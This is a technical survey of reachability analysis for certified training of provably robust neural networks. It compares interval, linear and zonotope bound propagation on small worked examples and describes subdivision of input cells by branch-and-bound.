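# Subdivision-Based Reachability Analysis for Training Provably Robust Neural Networks

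## What it means to prove that a network is robust

Reachability analysis computes every output a neural network can produce from a given set of inputs, or a larger set that is certain to contain those outputs. It is mainly used to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the output in an unwanted way. Certified training uses the same computation during training so that these proofs succeed more often afterward. The computed sets are often much larger than the true ones. One remedy is subdivision, which splits the input set into smaller pieces and bounds the outputs of each piece separately.

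Robustness proofs are needed because ordinary training produces networks that are accurate but fragile. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier recognises a panda, then labels the same picture a gibbon with high confidence after a small change to the pixels. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing can find some of them, but it cannot show that there are none left.

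### From a set of inputs to a set of outputs

Take a trained network f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. In a classifier the outputs are scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Take also one input x, say an image, and suppose that each of its coordinates may be off by up to ε. The inputs this allows form the perturbation ball:

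B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The ball is a cube, because the limit applies to each coordinate separately. Researchers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, and two common radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which are two and eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Changes this small are barely visible, but the ball still contains a vast number of images. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. At ε = 2/255 each value can take up to five levels, so the ball around a single photograph holds up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ different image files.

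Sampling from such a ball can miss much of the range of outputs that the network reaches. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, tested sampling on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input image. They took a cube of radius 0.001 around an image of a handwritten digit, ran a billion of the cube's corners through the network and recorded the range of each output pixel. These ranges were about half as wide as ranges they could prove the network reaches.

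A directed search does better, but it can still miss images that the network misclassifies. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues ran 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts against a small network, using an image of an eight and ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive solver found another image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

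The alternative is to treat the whole ball as one object and ask for its image under the network, the reachable set:

R = { f(x′) : x′ in B(x, ε) }

Any question about the outputs for the perturbed inputs is a question about R, but R is hard to compute. Deciding even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The time can also increase abruptly as ε grows. On a network with one hidden layer of four neurons, the exact method that Kopetzki and Günnemann tried took about 15 milliseconds at ε = 0.01 but had not finished after three days at ε = 0.02.

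Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set R̂ that contains R and may be larger. It might be a box with a lower and an upper limit for each output, computed by propagating limits through the network layer by layer. This approach is sound because any property that holds for every point of R̂ also holds for every point of R. But if some point of R̂ lacks the property, the bound alone is not enough to determine whether a perturbed input really produces that output, which would be a fault in the network, or whether the point is one of the extra ones that no input produces.

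*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a proof that fails on a robust network. The network has two inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, and the claim is that class 1 scores higher than class 2 everywhere in that range. The claim is true because the score of class 2 minus the score of class 1 has a maximum of −0.3, which is below zero. The simplest layer-by-layer method returns an upper bound of 0.6, which is correct but doesn't prove the claim because it is above zero. The tightest possible box around the same outputs would have been enough to prove it.

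A verifier can return three verdicts, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 (proved), −1 (counterexample found) and 0 (inconclusive). A negative verdict needs its own evidence, either a concrete bad input or an under-approximation, which is a set that lies wholly inside R. A complete verifier always reaches one of the two definite verdicts if it has enough time, while an incomplete one computes its bound and stops. Both kinds of verifier usually prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the theoretical network. The deployed program differs slightly from this function because it rounds its arithmetic.

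### The guarantee for classification and for regression

For a classifier, let t be the correct class and j any other. The margin against j is the difference of the two scores:

mⱼ(x′) = fₜ(x′) − fⱼ(x′)

The network is robust at x if every margin is positive for every x′ in the ball, even if the scores themselves change. A verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over the ball, and if all these bounds are positive, they prove that the network is robust at x. The definition of robustness assumes that t is the right answer throughout the ball. This is reasonable for small ε, but the proof does not check it.

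Because there is one margin per rival class, a partial guarantee can also be useful. Kopetzki and Günnemann examined a six-class classifier of breast tissue. The dataset's creators consider it crucial to distinguish carcinoma from three of the other classes, but much less important to distinguish those three from one another. The network was not robust among those three, but carcinoma was robust against every other class, which a single yes-or-no result would not have shown.

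Regression has no classes, so it needs a different guarantee. One can require a ≤ f(x′) ≤ b over the whole ball for a fixed interval [a, b], or require the output to stay within a fixed distance δ of the target. Kopetzki and Günnemann use a criterion that needs no target. After standardising inputs and outputs, they count a model as robust if the reachable set is no wider, in any output dimension, than the input set. This captures the idea that close inputs should give close outputs, but it does not test whether the outputs are correct, so a network that returns the same number for every input counts as robust because its outputs have zero spread.

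The margin condition and the interval condition can both be written as linear inequalities in the network's outputs. Gowal and colleagues use the general form c·f(x′) + d ≤ 0 for all x′ in the set. To compare two classes, c is chosen so that c·f(x′) equals the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, and d is zero. The interval condition requires two inequalities, f(x′) − b ≤ 0 and a − f(x′) ≤ 0. A method that bounds linear functions of the output can therefore be used to prove both conditions.

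### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the label y. To train for robustness one replaces the loss at x by the largest loss anywhere in the ball,

worst-case loss = max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ in B(x, ε) }

and looks for parameters that make its average over the data small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2018. Finding the maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so a training method has to approximate it.

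Adversarial training approximates it from below. At each step it runs a search such as PGD, takes the worst input the search has found and trains on the loss there. That input lies in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum, and it may fall well short. Certified training approximates the maximum from above. It computes lower bounds on all the margins and evaluates the loss as if the margins were really that bad. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithm of 1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ), with the sum running over the wrong classes. It rises whenever a margin falls, so the result cannot be smaller than the true maximum. Durand puts the three quantities in a chain:

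adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

For the small network of Mao and colleagues, the certified loss is nearly twice the true worst-case loss. The network's worst margin is 0.3, which gives a worst-case loss of ln(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.55. No attack can find a higher loss. The loose bound puts the worst margin at −0.6, which gives a certified loss of ln(1 + e^0.6), or about 1.04. With two classes, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the network classifies correctly, so the network is robust, but the loose bound fails to prove it. Gradient descent on the certified loss will therefore keep changing the network until the bound proves it robust. These changes make the network easier to verify, but they are also one way certified training can reduce accuracy.

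Lowering the certified loss far enough must also lower the worst-case loss, whereas lowering the adversarial loss may not. A low value of either loss on the training set doesn't prove robustness for other inputs, so a verifier has to check those after training. Because of this later check, some recent methods can use a training loss that is no longer a strict upper bound on the worst-case loss. Some average the adversarial and certified losses, and another bounds the outputs only over a small box inside the ball.

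### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share on which it stays correct under a particular attack, often AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves correct classification over the entire ball. The network's true robust accuracy is usually unknown, but it lies between the certified and empirical robust accuracies.

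De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured all three on CIFAR-10 for two networks of the same architecture at each radius. The first had only adversarial training. The second was trained with a loss that mixes attacks with certified bounds, and it also learned to imitate the first network's internal features.

| Radius ε | Training | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
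|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | with certified bounds | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | with certified bounds | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

The certified column covers only the first 500 test images, because verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so much computation, so small differences between columns mean little. The difference in the first row is large enough to matter. The attack failed on 73 per cent of the images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only about 1 per cent. The remaining images that withstood the attack have neither a counterexample nor a proof, so the 1.2 is not evidence that the network is weak. In the second row, this undecided share shrinks to about six points, but clean accuracy is nearly seven points lower.

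Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Gowal and colleagues count an image as attackable if their solver cannot determine within the time limit whether it is, so their figures may understate a network's robustness. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has a certified accuracy of 44.1 per cent at ε = 2/255 when verified with simple interval bounds and 50.0 per cent when verified with the much slower solver.

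The published percentages are also too optimistic as a forecast for new inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test set. When Kaulen's group tuned on held-out training data instead, every resulting trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse. The individual certificates are still valid.

### Around each point, or over a whole region

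Certified accuracy counts local guarantees, each covering one ball around one test input. A new image will almost certainly lie outside all of those balls and need its own proof. A much broader guarantee is hard to formulate for images, since nobody can specify the set of all pictures a camera might produce.

Networks in control systems often have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning and known limits. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose inputs include distance and speed. For such networks, we can require a property to hold for every input in a box [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₙ, uₙ] that isn't centred on a data point. Control needs this kind of guarantee because the controller's output changes the system's state, which determines the next input. The system will reach states that no test set contains, and if the guarantee doesn't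 cover one of them, it may not hold for any state that follows.

Global robustness is a stronger requirement over the same kind of box. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it concerns the relationship between the network's outputs at different inputs, so a proof has to follow more than one run of the network at once. A classifier cannot be robust everywhere, because a ball centred close to the boundary between two classes contains inputs of both. One option is to require robustness only where the network's confidence is high. But according to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), earlier verifiers for this confidence-based version handled at most tens of neurons, while tools for local robustness handle thousands.

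A fixed requirement over a box is easier, because it involves one run of the network at a time. The perturbation ball is a box, so a method that bounds the outputs over a ball also bounds them over a region of states. But a region may span the full range of each coordinate, whereas a ball of radius 2/255 spans less than 2 per cent of it. Durand finds that for small networks with few inputs, the standard over-approximations are quick to compute over such regions but too loose to prove the properties of interest.

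## Bounding a network's output over one cell

A cell is a box of inputs, such as a perturbation ball or a region of aircraft states. Three widely used methods bound a network's output over one cell: interval bound propagation (IBP), linear bound propagation and zonotope propagation. They differ mainly in how much information they keep about how neurons' values vary together.

The networks alternate affine layers and activation layers. An affine layer maps its input z to Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in its input separately. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

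A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods:

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x between −1 and 1

When x is negative, the second neuron outputs zero, and y = x + 1 rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, both neurons are active and their difference, y, stays at 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

### Interval bound propagation

IBP stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron and nothing else. To take these limits through an affine layer, Gowal and colleagues convert them to a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2, and compute

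c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The absolute values are needed because an input that moves by up to rⱼ can push output i up or down by |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ, whatever the sign of the weight. In a box, all the inputs can move in the worst direction at once, so these contributions add up.

The activation step is simpler. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so each takes its smallest value at the lower limit and its largest at the upper limit:

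l′ = σ(l), u′ = σ(u)

The result is sound because each layer's box contains everything the layer can output from the previous box. The first box is the cell itself, so the last box contains every output the network can produce from the cell.

The method also takes little computation. Using lower and upper limits directly would take four matrix products per affine layer, because positive and negative weights need different limits. Using the centre and radius takes only two. An ordinary evaluation of the network (a forward pass) takes one, so IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

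For the example network, the cell has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer has weights 1 and 1 and biases 1 and 0, so its outputs have centres 1 and 0 and both have radius 1, which gives the intervals [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 1]. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so the output has centre 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. IBP therefore returns [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range.

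The network outputs −1 only if the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. These happen only at x = −1 and x = 1 respectively, so no single x produces −1. IBP cannot rule out −1, because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that both depend on the same x.

The affine step gives the tightest possible box, but that box includes unreachable points when the true output set is not a box. The example network in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* shows this in two dimensions. Its first layer maps x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. This turns the unit square into a diamond of area 2, but the smallest box around the diamond has area 4. IBP passes the whole box to the next layer, although half of it is unreachable.

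Mao and colleagues make the loss precise for networks without activation functions. With two layers and an input radius of ε in every coordinate, the tightest box around the outputs and the IBP box have the same centre but different radii:

tightest radius = |W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε

Here ε is a vector whose entries are all equal. The tightest box is computed by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute (x + 1) − x, which is always 1. The tightest box has radius |1 − 1| = 0, while IBP gets a radius of 1 + 1 = 2 and returns [−1, 3].

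IBP is exact for such a network only if, for every input and every output, the products of weights along all the paths connecting them have the same sign or are zero. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, but they can represent far fewer functions. Few other networks satisfy it. If a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Randomly initialised networks are far from meeting the condition. Mao and colleagues show that the ratio of their tightest radius to their IBP radius falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, although training against IBP bounds raises it.

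Part of the loss of precision is easy to avoid. A robustness proof needs bounds on the margins between scores, and the scores depend on the same neurons in the last hidden layer. Suppose one such neuron h lies in [0, 1] and the two scores are 3h + 1 and 2h. Bounding them separately gives [1, 4] and [0, 2], which only guarantees a margin of at least −1. But the margin is h + 1, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last affine layer and bound the margin directly. This also works with the other two methods.

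### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For each output, it finds two linear functions of the input, one never above the output and one never below it, and converts them into numerical bounds only at the end. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version.

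Affine layers are already linear, so only the activations need approximating. Suppose a ReLU receives a number z between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Both cases are linear and cost no precision. If l < 0 < u, the sign of z is undecided, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: az, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope a from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. CROWN uses the slope that minimizes the area between the line and the graph. That area is (a l² + (1 − a) u²)/2, which is linear in a, so the best choice is at one end of the range, a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

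The method then works backwards from the output, which is called back-substitution. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and the method repeats the replacement until only the network's input is left. The result has the form p·x + q, and its maximum over a cell with centre c and radius r is

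p·c + q + |p|·r

The lower bound follows the same steps with the two lines exchanged. The method takes absolute values only in this last step, after combining all the terms in each input coordinate, so that terms with opposite signs can cancel first.

In the example network, the first neuron receives a number in [0, 2], so its ReLU does nothing. The second receives a number in [−1, 1] and is undecided. Its upper line is (x + 1)/2 and its lower line is ax. Because it enters the output with weight −1, the upper bound on y uses its lower line and the lower bound uses its upper line:

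y ≤ (x + 1) − ax = 1 + (1 − a)x

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2

The lower bound is smallest at x = −1, where it is 0. With a = 1, x cancels out of the upper bound, leaving 1, so the method returns the true range [0, 1]. With a = 0, the upper bound is x + 1, which reaches 2, so the method returns [0, 2].

CROWN's area rule cannot choose between these two slopes, because u and |l| are both 1. Zhang and colleagues give ties to slope 1, which yields the exact answer here. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes the same rule with ties going to slope 0, which yields [0, 2]. The rule sets each neuron's slope in isolation, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron. If the network output relu(x) alone, slope 0 would give the correct lower bound of 0 and slope 1 would give −1. IBP would also give 0, so CROWN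 is not always tighter than IBP. A fixed slope of 0 is never worse than IBP, because both lines of the relaxation then stay within the interval that IBP uses.

One can also keep both lower lines at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) does this for the interval in the example, [−1, 1]. The lines 0, z and (z + 1)/2 enclose the ReLU in a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains its graph. For the example network, the triangle gives [0, 1] without having to choose a slope. But finding the bound requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with many inequalities, whereas CROWN only evaluates a formula.

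Two lines can enclose other activation functions as well. Where tanh receives only positive numbers, its graph bends downwards, so the straight line between its end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it receives only negative numbers, the straight line lies above the graph and any tangent lies below it. If the inputs can have either sign, CROWN draws a line from one end point that is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, and finds the point of contact by binary search.

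Back-substitution takes much more computation than IBP. The two lines around a neuron depend on its limits l and u, and CROWN gets these by running a separate back-substitution for every hidden layer. For m layers of n neurons each, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, according to Zhang and colleagues. IBP takes on the order of mn², so for seven layers of 1,024 neurons CROWN needs thousands of times as many. A variant called CROWN-IBP reduces the computation by taking the limits of the hidden neurons from IBP and running back-substitution only once, from the output.

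On a network of that size for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which they could prove that the network would not mistake an image for one randomly chosen other class. CROWN reached an average of 0.00169 over 100 images, taking about 17 seconds per image on a single processor thread. An earlier method that forces both lines to have the same slope reached 0.00134. Choosing the slope freely raised the average by 26 per cent, but the result was still less than a quarter of 2/255, the smaller of the two common radii. The network was trained in the ordinary way, and a better bound alone was not enough to certify it at a useful radius.

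### Zonotope propagation

A zonotope also records how neurons vary together, but it moves forwards through the network as IBP does. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, which form the columns of a matrix G:

{ c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

The input cell is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate, each as long as the cell's radius in that direction. Two neurons that depend on the same input coordinate both have an entry in its generator, so the same coefficient in β affects both, a dependence that IBP discards.

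An affine layer maps the zonotope to another one with centre Wc + b and generators WG. This step is exact for any number of consecutive affine layers. The diamond from the two-dimensional example is a zonotope with two generators, so no unreachable corners appear. The bounds of a single neuron are its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in all the generators.

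Settled ReLUs are exact too, but for an undecided one the true set of outputs has a kink that no zonotope can reproduce. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the standard replacement:

relu(z) ≈ λz + μ + μβₙₑw, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The existing generators shrink by the factor λ, the centre shifts by μ, and a new generator of size μ covers the error. The new generator has an entry only for this neuron, because the relation between this neuron's error and those of other neurons is unknown. Later affine layers spread it to every neuron that depends on this one, so their dependence on the error is also preserved.

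In the example, write x = β₁. The first neuron outputs 1 + β₁. For the second neuron l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and its output is 0.25 + 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂. Subtracting gives

y = 0.75 + 0.5β₁ − 0.25β₂

with limits 0.75 ± 0.75, or [0, 1.5]. Taken alone, the second neuron has limits [−0.5, 1], which is worse than the [0, 1] that IBP finds for it. The zonotope is tighter at the output because half of β₁ cancels in the subtraction.

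The result falls halfway between the two CROWN results because the replacement confines the ReLU to a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here. The upper edge is CROWN's upper line, and the lower edge is CROWN's lower line with a = λ. Jovanović and colleagues therefore treat zonotope propagation and linear bounds with equal slopes as the same relaxation. Its slope changes gradually as l and u change, whereas the slope of CROWN's lower line jumps between 0 and 1.

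The shared generators also help when comparing two classes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example scores 2 + β₁ and 4 + β₁ + β₂. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so intervals alone cannot show which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels β₁ and leaves 2 + β₂, which is at least 1, so the second class always scores higher.

The same method applies to other activations. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) uses a line with the function's average slope between l and u, then finds the largest and smallest difference between the function and the line. For ReLU, it only needs to check l, 0 and u. For tanh and the sigmoid, it checks l, u and the points where the curve has the same slope as the line, and it gives formulas for those points. It then shifts the centre by the midpoint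 of the two differences and adds a new generator whose size is half the distance between them.

This method takes more computation than IBP because it tracks many generators. A CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072 of them, and each undecided neuron adds another. Every affine layer multiplies its weights by every generator, whereas IBP multiplies them by only two vectors. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation is of the order of m²n³, the same as for CROWN. Koller and colleagues report that bounding the outputs of a six-layer convolutional network for 10,000 MNIST images (small pictures of handwritten digits) takes about 30 minutes, or about 0.18 seconds per image.

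Debbas and colleagues also tighten zonotopes by adding two inequalities for each undecided neuron, relu(z) ≥ 0 and relu(z) ≥ z. These reduce the strip to the triangle, but computing bounds then requires linear programs again. They study the error caused by storing a network at low numerical precision, where plain zonotopes ran nearly 300 times as fast on average as an earlier method based on linear bounds. The constrained version ran only about three to five times as fast as that method at the two smallest radii they tested, though its bounds were much tighter.

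### Tightness, cost and gradients

Jovanović and colleagues compared the methods' tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST classifier. They increased ε step by step and recorded the share of images that each method could certify. They scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, with a larger area meaning tighter bounds.

| Method | Bounds on the example | Tightness score | Cost for m layers of n neurons | Bound as a function of the weights |
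|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−1, 2] | 0.73 | order of mn² | continuous, simple |
| Zonotope | [0, 1.5] | 3.00 | order of m²n³ | continuous, highly curved |
| CROWN | [0, 1] or [0, 2] | 3.36 | order of m²n³ | jumps, highly curved |

CROWN-IBP scored 2.15, so taking the hidden limits from IBP loses much of the gain. The ranking is empirical, and Jovanović and colleagues note that for most pairs of methods nobody can prove that one is always tighter. The example shows why, since CROWN can be tighter or looser than the zonotope depending on how it breaks a tie. All these bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the tightest lower and upper limits.

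The last column matters for training because gradient descent uses how the bound changes when the weights change slightly. All three methods consist of operations such as matrix products, absolute values, maxima and divisions, so standard software can differentiate them. But the gradient is only useful if it predicts how a small step in the weights will change the bound.

A small change to the example shows how this can fail. Give the second neuron a bias w, so that y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x + w), and let w vary near zero. The true maximum of y is 1 − w, which changes smoothly. CROWN's upper bound is 2 for any slightly negative w, because its rule then selects slope 0. At w = 0 the rule switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to 1. Just below w = 0, the bound's gradient is therefore zero, even though a tiny increase in w would halve the bound. The zonotope's upper bound is 2 − (1 + w)²/2,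 which has no jump. IBP's upper bound stays at 2, so it has no jump either, but its gradient with respect to w is zero.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and zonotope bounds are continuous in the weights, and they find many jumps in CROWN's bounds on a five-layer MNIST network. In their analysis, IBP bounds are piecewise linear when the first layer's weights move along a straight line. Zonotope and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) also depends on the weights. Each layer multiplies the possible degree, so with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, their formula gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. They also observed strongly curved bounds early in training runs.

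A tight bound can therefore be a poor training objective for gradient descent, and networks trained with IBP often have higher certified accuracy than networks trained with CROWN or zonotopes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) identifies combining tight bounds with a smooth loss as the key challenge of certified training.

Once a network is trained, gradients no longer matter, only the tightness of the bounds and the computation they require. The size of the cell then matters most, because the vertical gap between the zonotope's two lines is −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width u − l and disappears once the sign of z is settled. In the example, only one neuron is undecided, and splitting the cell at x = 0 settles its sign.

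## Splitting the input set to tighten the bound

A verifier usually subdivides a cell recursively, splitting only the parts whose bounds are still too loose to prove the property. The methods in this section work on a trained network with fixed weights.

### The recursive algorithm

Suppose that an output y must stay at or below a limit t everywhere in a cell C. The algorithm needs a bounding method, such as IBP, and a minimum cell width. It keeps a list of cells, which at first contains only C, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

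1. Take a cell from the list and compute an upper bound on y over it.
2. If the bound is at most t, accept the cell and return to step 1.
3. Run the network on a few points of the cell, such as its centre. If y exceeds t at one of them, stop and report that point as a counterexample.
4. If the cell's longest side is no longer than the minimum width, set the cell aside as undecided and return to step 1.
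5. Otherwise cut the cell in two and add both halves to the list.

If the algorithm accepts every cell, it has proved the property over the whole of C. If it sets some cells aside, the verdict for C is inconclusive, but the proof still holds on the accepted cells. This procedure is a form of branch-and-bound, a general optimisation technique that researchers also use to prove that controlled systems are stable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that several earlier verifiers fit the same scheme, including two that grew out of logical solvers. These verifiers differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they bound it.

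We can use the algorithm with IBP to prove y ≤ 1.3 for the example from the previous section, y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) with x between −1 and 1. The true range of y is [0, 1]. The bound over the whole cell is 2, which is too high, so the algorithm cuts the cell at 0. On [−1, 0] the bound is 1, and the algorithm accepts that half. On [0, 1] the bound is still 2. Cutting this half gives two cells with a bound of 1.5, and cutting those gives four cells with a bound of 1.25, which is low enough. The proof takes nine bound computations and ends with five accepted cells, one of width 1 and four of width 0.25. A uniform grid of width 0.25 would need only eight computations, but we would have to know in advance that this width was small enough.

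The method is sound however the input set C is divided, as long as the cells cover it. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be cells that together cover C, and let R̂ᵢ be a set that contains every output the network f produces from Cᵢ. Any x in C lies in at least one cell Cᵢ, so f(x) lies in R̂ᵢ. Every output from C therefore lies in the union of R̂₁, …, R̂ₙ. The cells may overlap or differ in size, and the verifier may use different bounding methods on different cells. Cutting a cell in two leaves no gap, so the cells still cover C after any number of cuts.

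Splitting never loosens an IBP bound, because the limits for the smaller box lie within the limits for the larger box at every layer. Splitting can loosen a CROWN bound, however. On the full cell [−1, 1], with ties going to slope 1, CROWN gives an upper bound of 1 on y. On the smaller cell [−1, 0.5], the second neuron has l = −1 and u = 0.5, so CROWN's area rule gives slope 0. The upper bound is then x + 1, which reaches 1.5. The verifier can keep the old bound whenever the new one is worse, because a bound for a cell also holds on every part of that cell.

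### How quickly the bound tightens

In the example, halving the width of the cells halves the excess of the IBP bound:

| Cell width | Number of cells | Union of the IBP bounds | Excess over the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | [−1, 2] | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | [0, 1.5] | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | [0, 1.25] | 0.25 |

All of the remaining excess comes from the right half, because to the left of zero the second neuron outputs zero and IBP is exact. On a cell [a, a + h] to the right of zero, the first neuron lies in [a + 1, a + h + 1] and the second in [a, a + h]. IBP subtracts these intervals and gets [1 − h, 1 + h], although y is 1 throughout the cell.

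Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, prove a general limit of this kind. If w is the longest side of a cell, the IBP bound over that cell is wider than the true range by at most γw, where

γ = ξᴸ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖

Here L is the number of layers and ξ is the steepest slope of the activation functions, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh. When w is the longest side, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. The proof bounds the largest interval width at each layer. An affine layer multiplies this width by at most ‖W‖, and an activation layer multiplies it by at most ξ. The final bound is therefore at most γw wide, and its excess cannot be larger than its width.

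In the example, ‖W₁‖ = 1 and ‖W₂‖ = 2, so γ = 2. Each cell to the right of zero reaches this limit because its bound has width 2h and its true range has width zero. The union has an excess of only h because the lower half of each bound, from 1 − h to 1, lies inside the true range.

The excess thus goes to zero as the cells shrink, but γ can be very large. If a network has six layers, each with ‖W‖ = 10, then γ is a million, and the theorem guarantees an excess below 1 only for cells narrower than a millionth. The excess may also stay positive at every cell width. In the example, IBP cannot prove y ≤ 1 at any width because its bound is always 1 + h. The algorithm therefore needs a minimum width.

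Linear bounds prove y ≤ 1 after a single cut at x = 0, because neither half contains an undecided ReLU. Cuts rarely land exactly on a kink, but for a first-layer neuron, only the cells that contain its kink still lose precision. Tanh is not exactly linear on any cell, but the gap between a smooth curve and the line joining its endpoints shrinks with the square of the interval's width. Halving a neuron's input interval therefore cuts the worst-case gap to about a quarter.

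### The number of cells

Halving every side of a d-dimensional cell produces 2ᵈ smaller cells, which is 4 for two inputs and 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce about 10²³⁶ cells.

Halving every side of a d-dimensional input box k times produces 2^(kd) cells. With IBP this reduces the guaranteed limit on the excess by a factor of 2^k, so making the limit eight times smaller takes 64 cells for two inputs and 32,768 for five. Cutting one side at a time produces fewer cells at each step, but the limit depends on the longest side, so it doesn't improve until the algorithm has cut every side of that length. To save computation, a verifier has to leave most cells large or find and split only the few inputs that cause most of the excess.

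### Choosing which cells to split

The simplest choice is to make all cells the same size. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) lays a uniform grid over the input set and runs the network once at the centre of each cell. It then computes, layer by layer, how far the output can move from that value. It keeps only the largest movement in each layer, so every neuron in a layer gets the same radius, which makes the bound looser than IBP. The method does not split cells automatically, so if the result is too loose, the user chooses a smaller cell radius and starts again.

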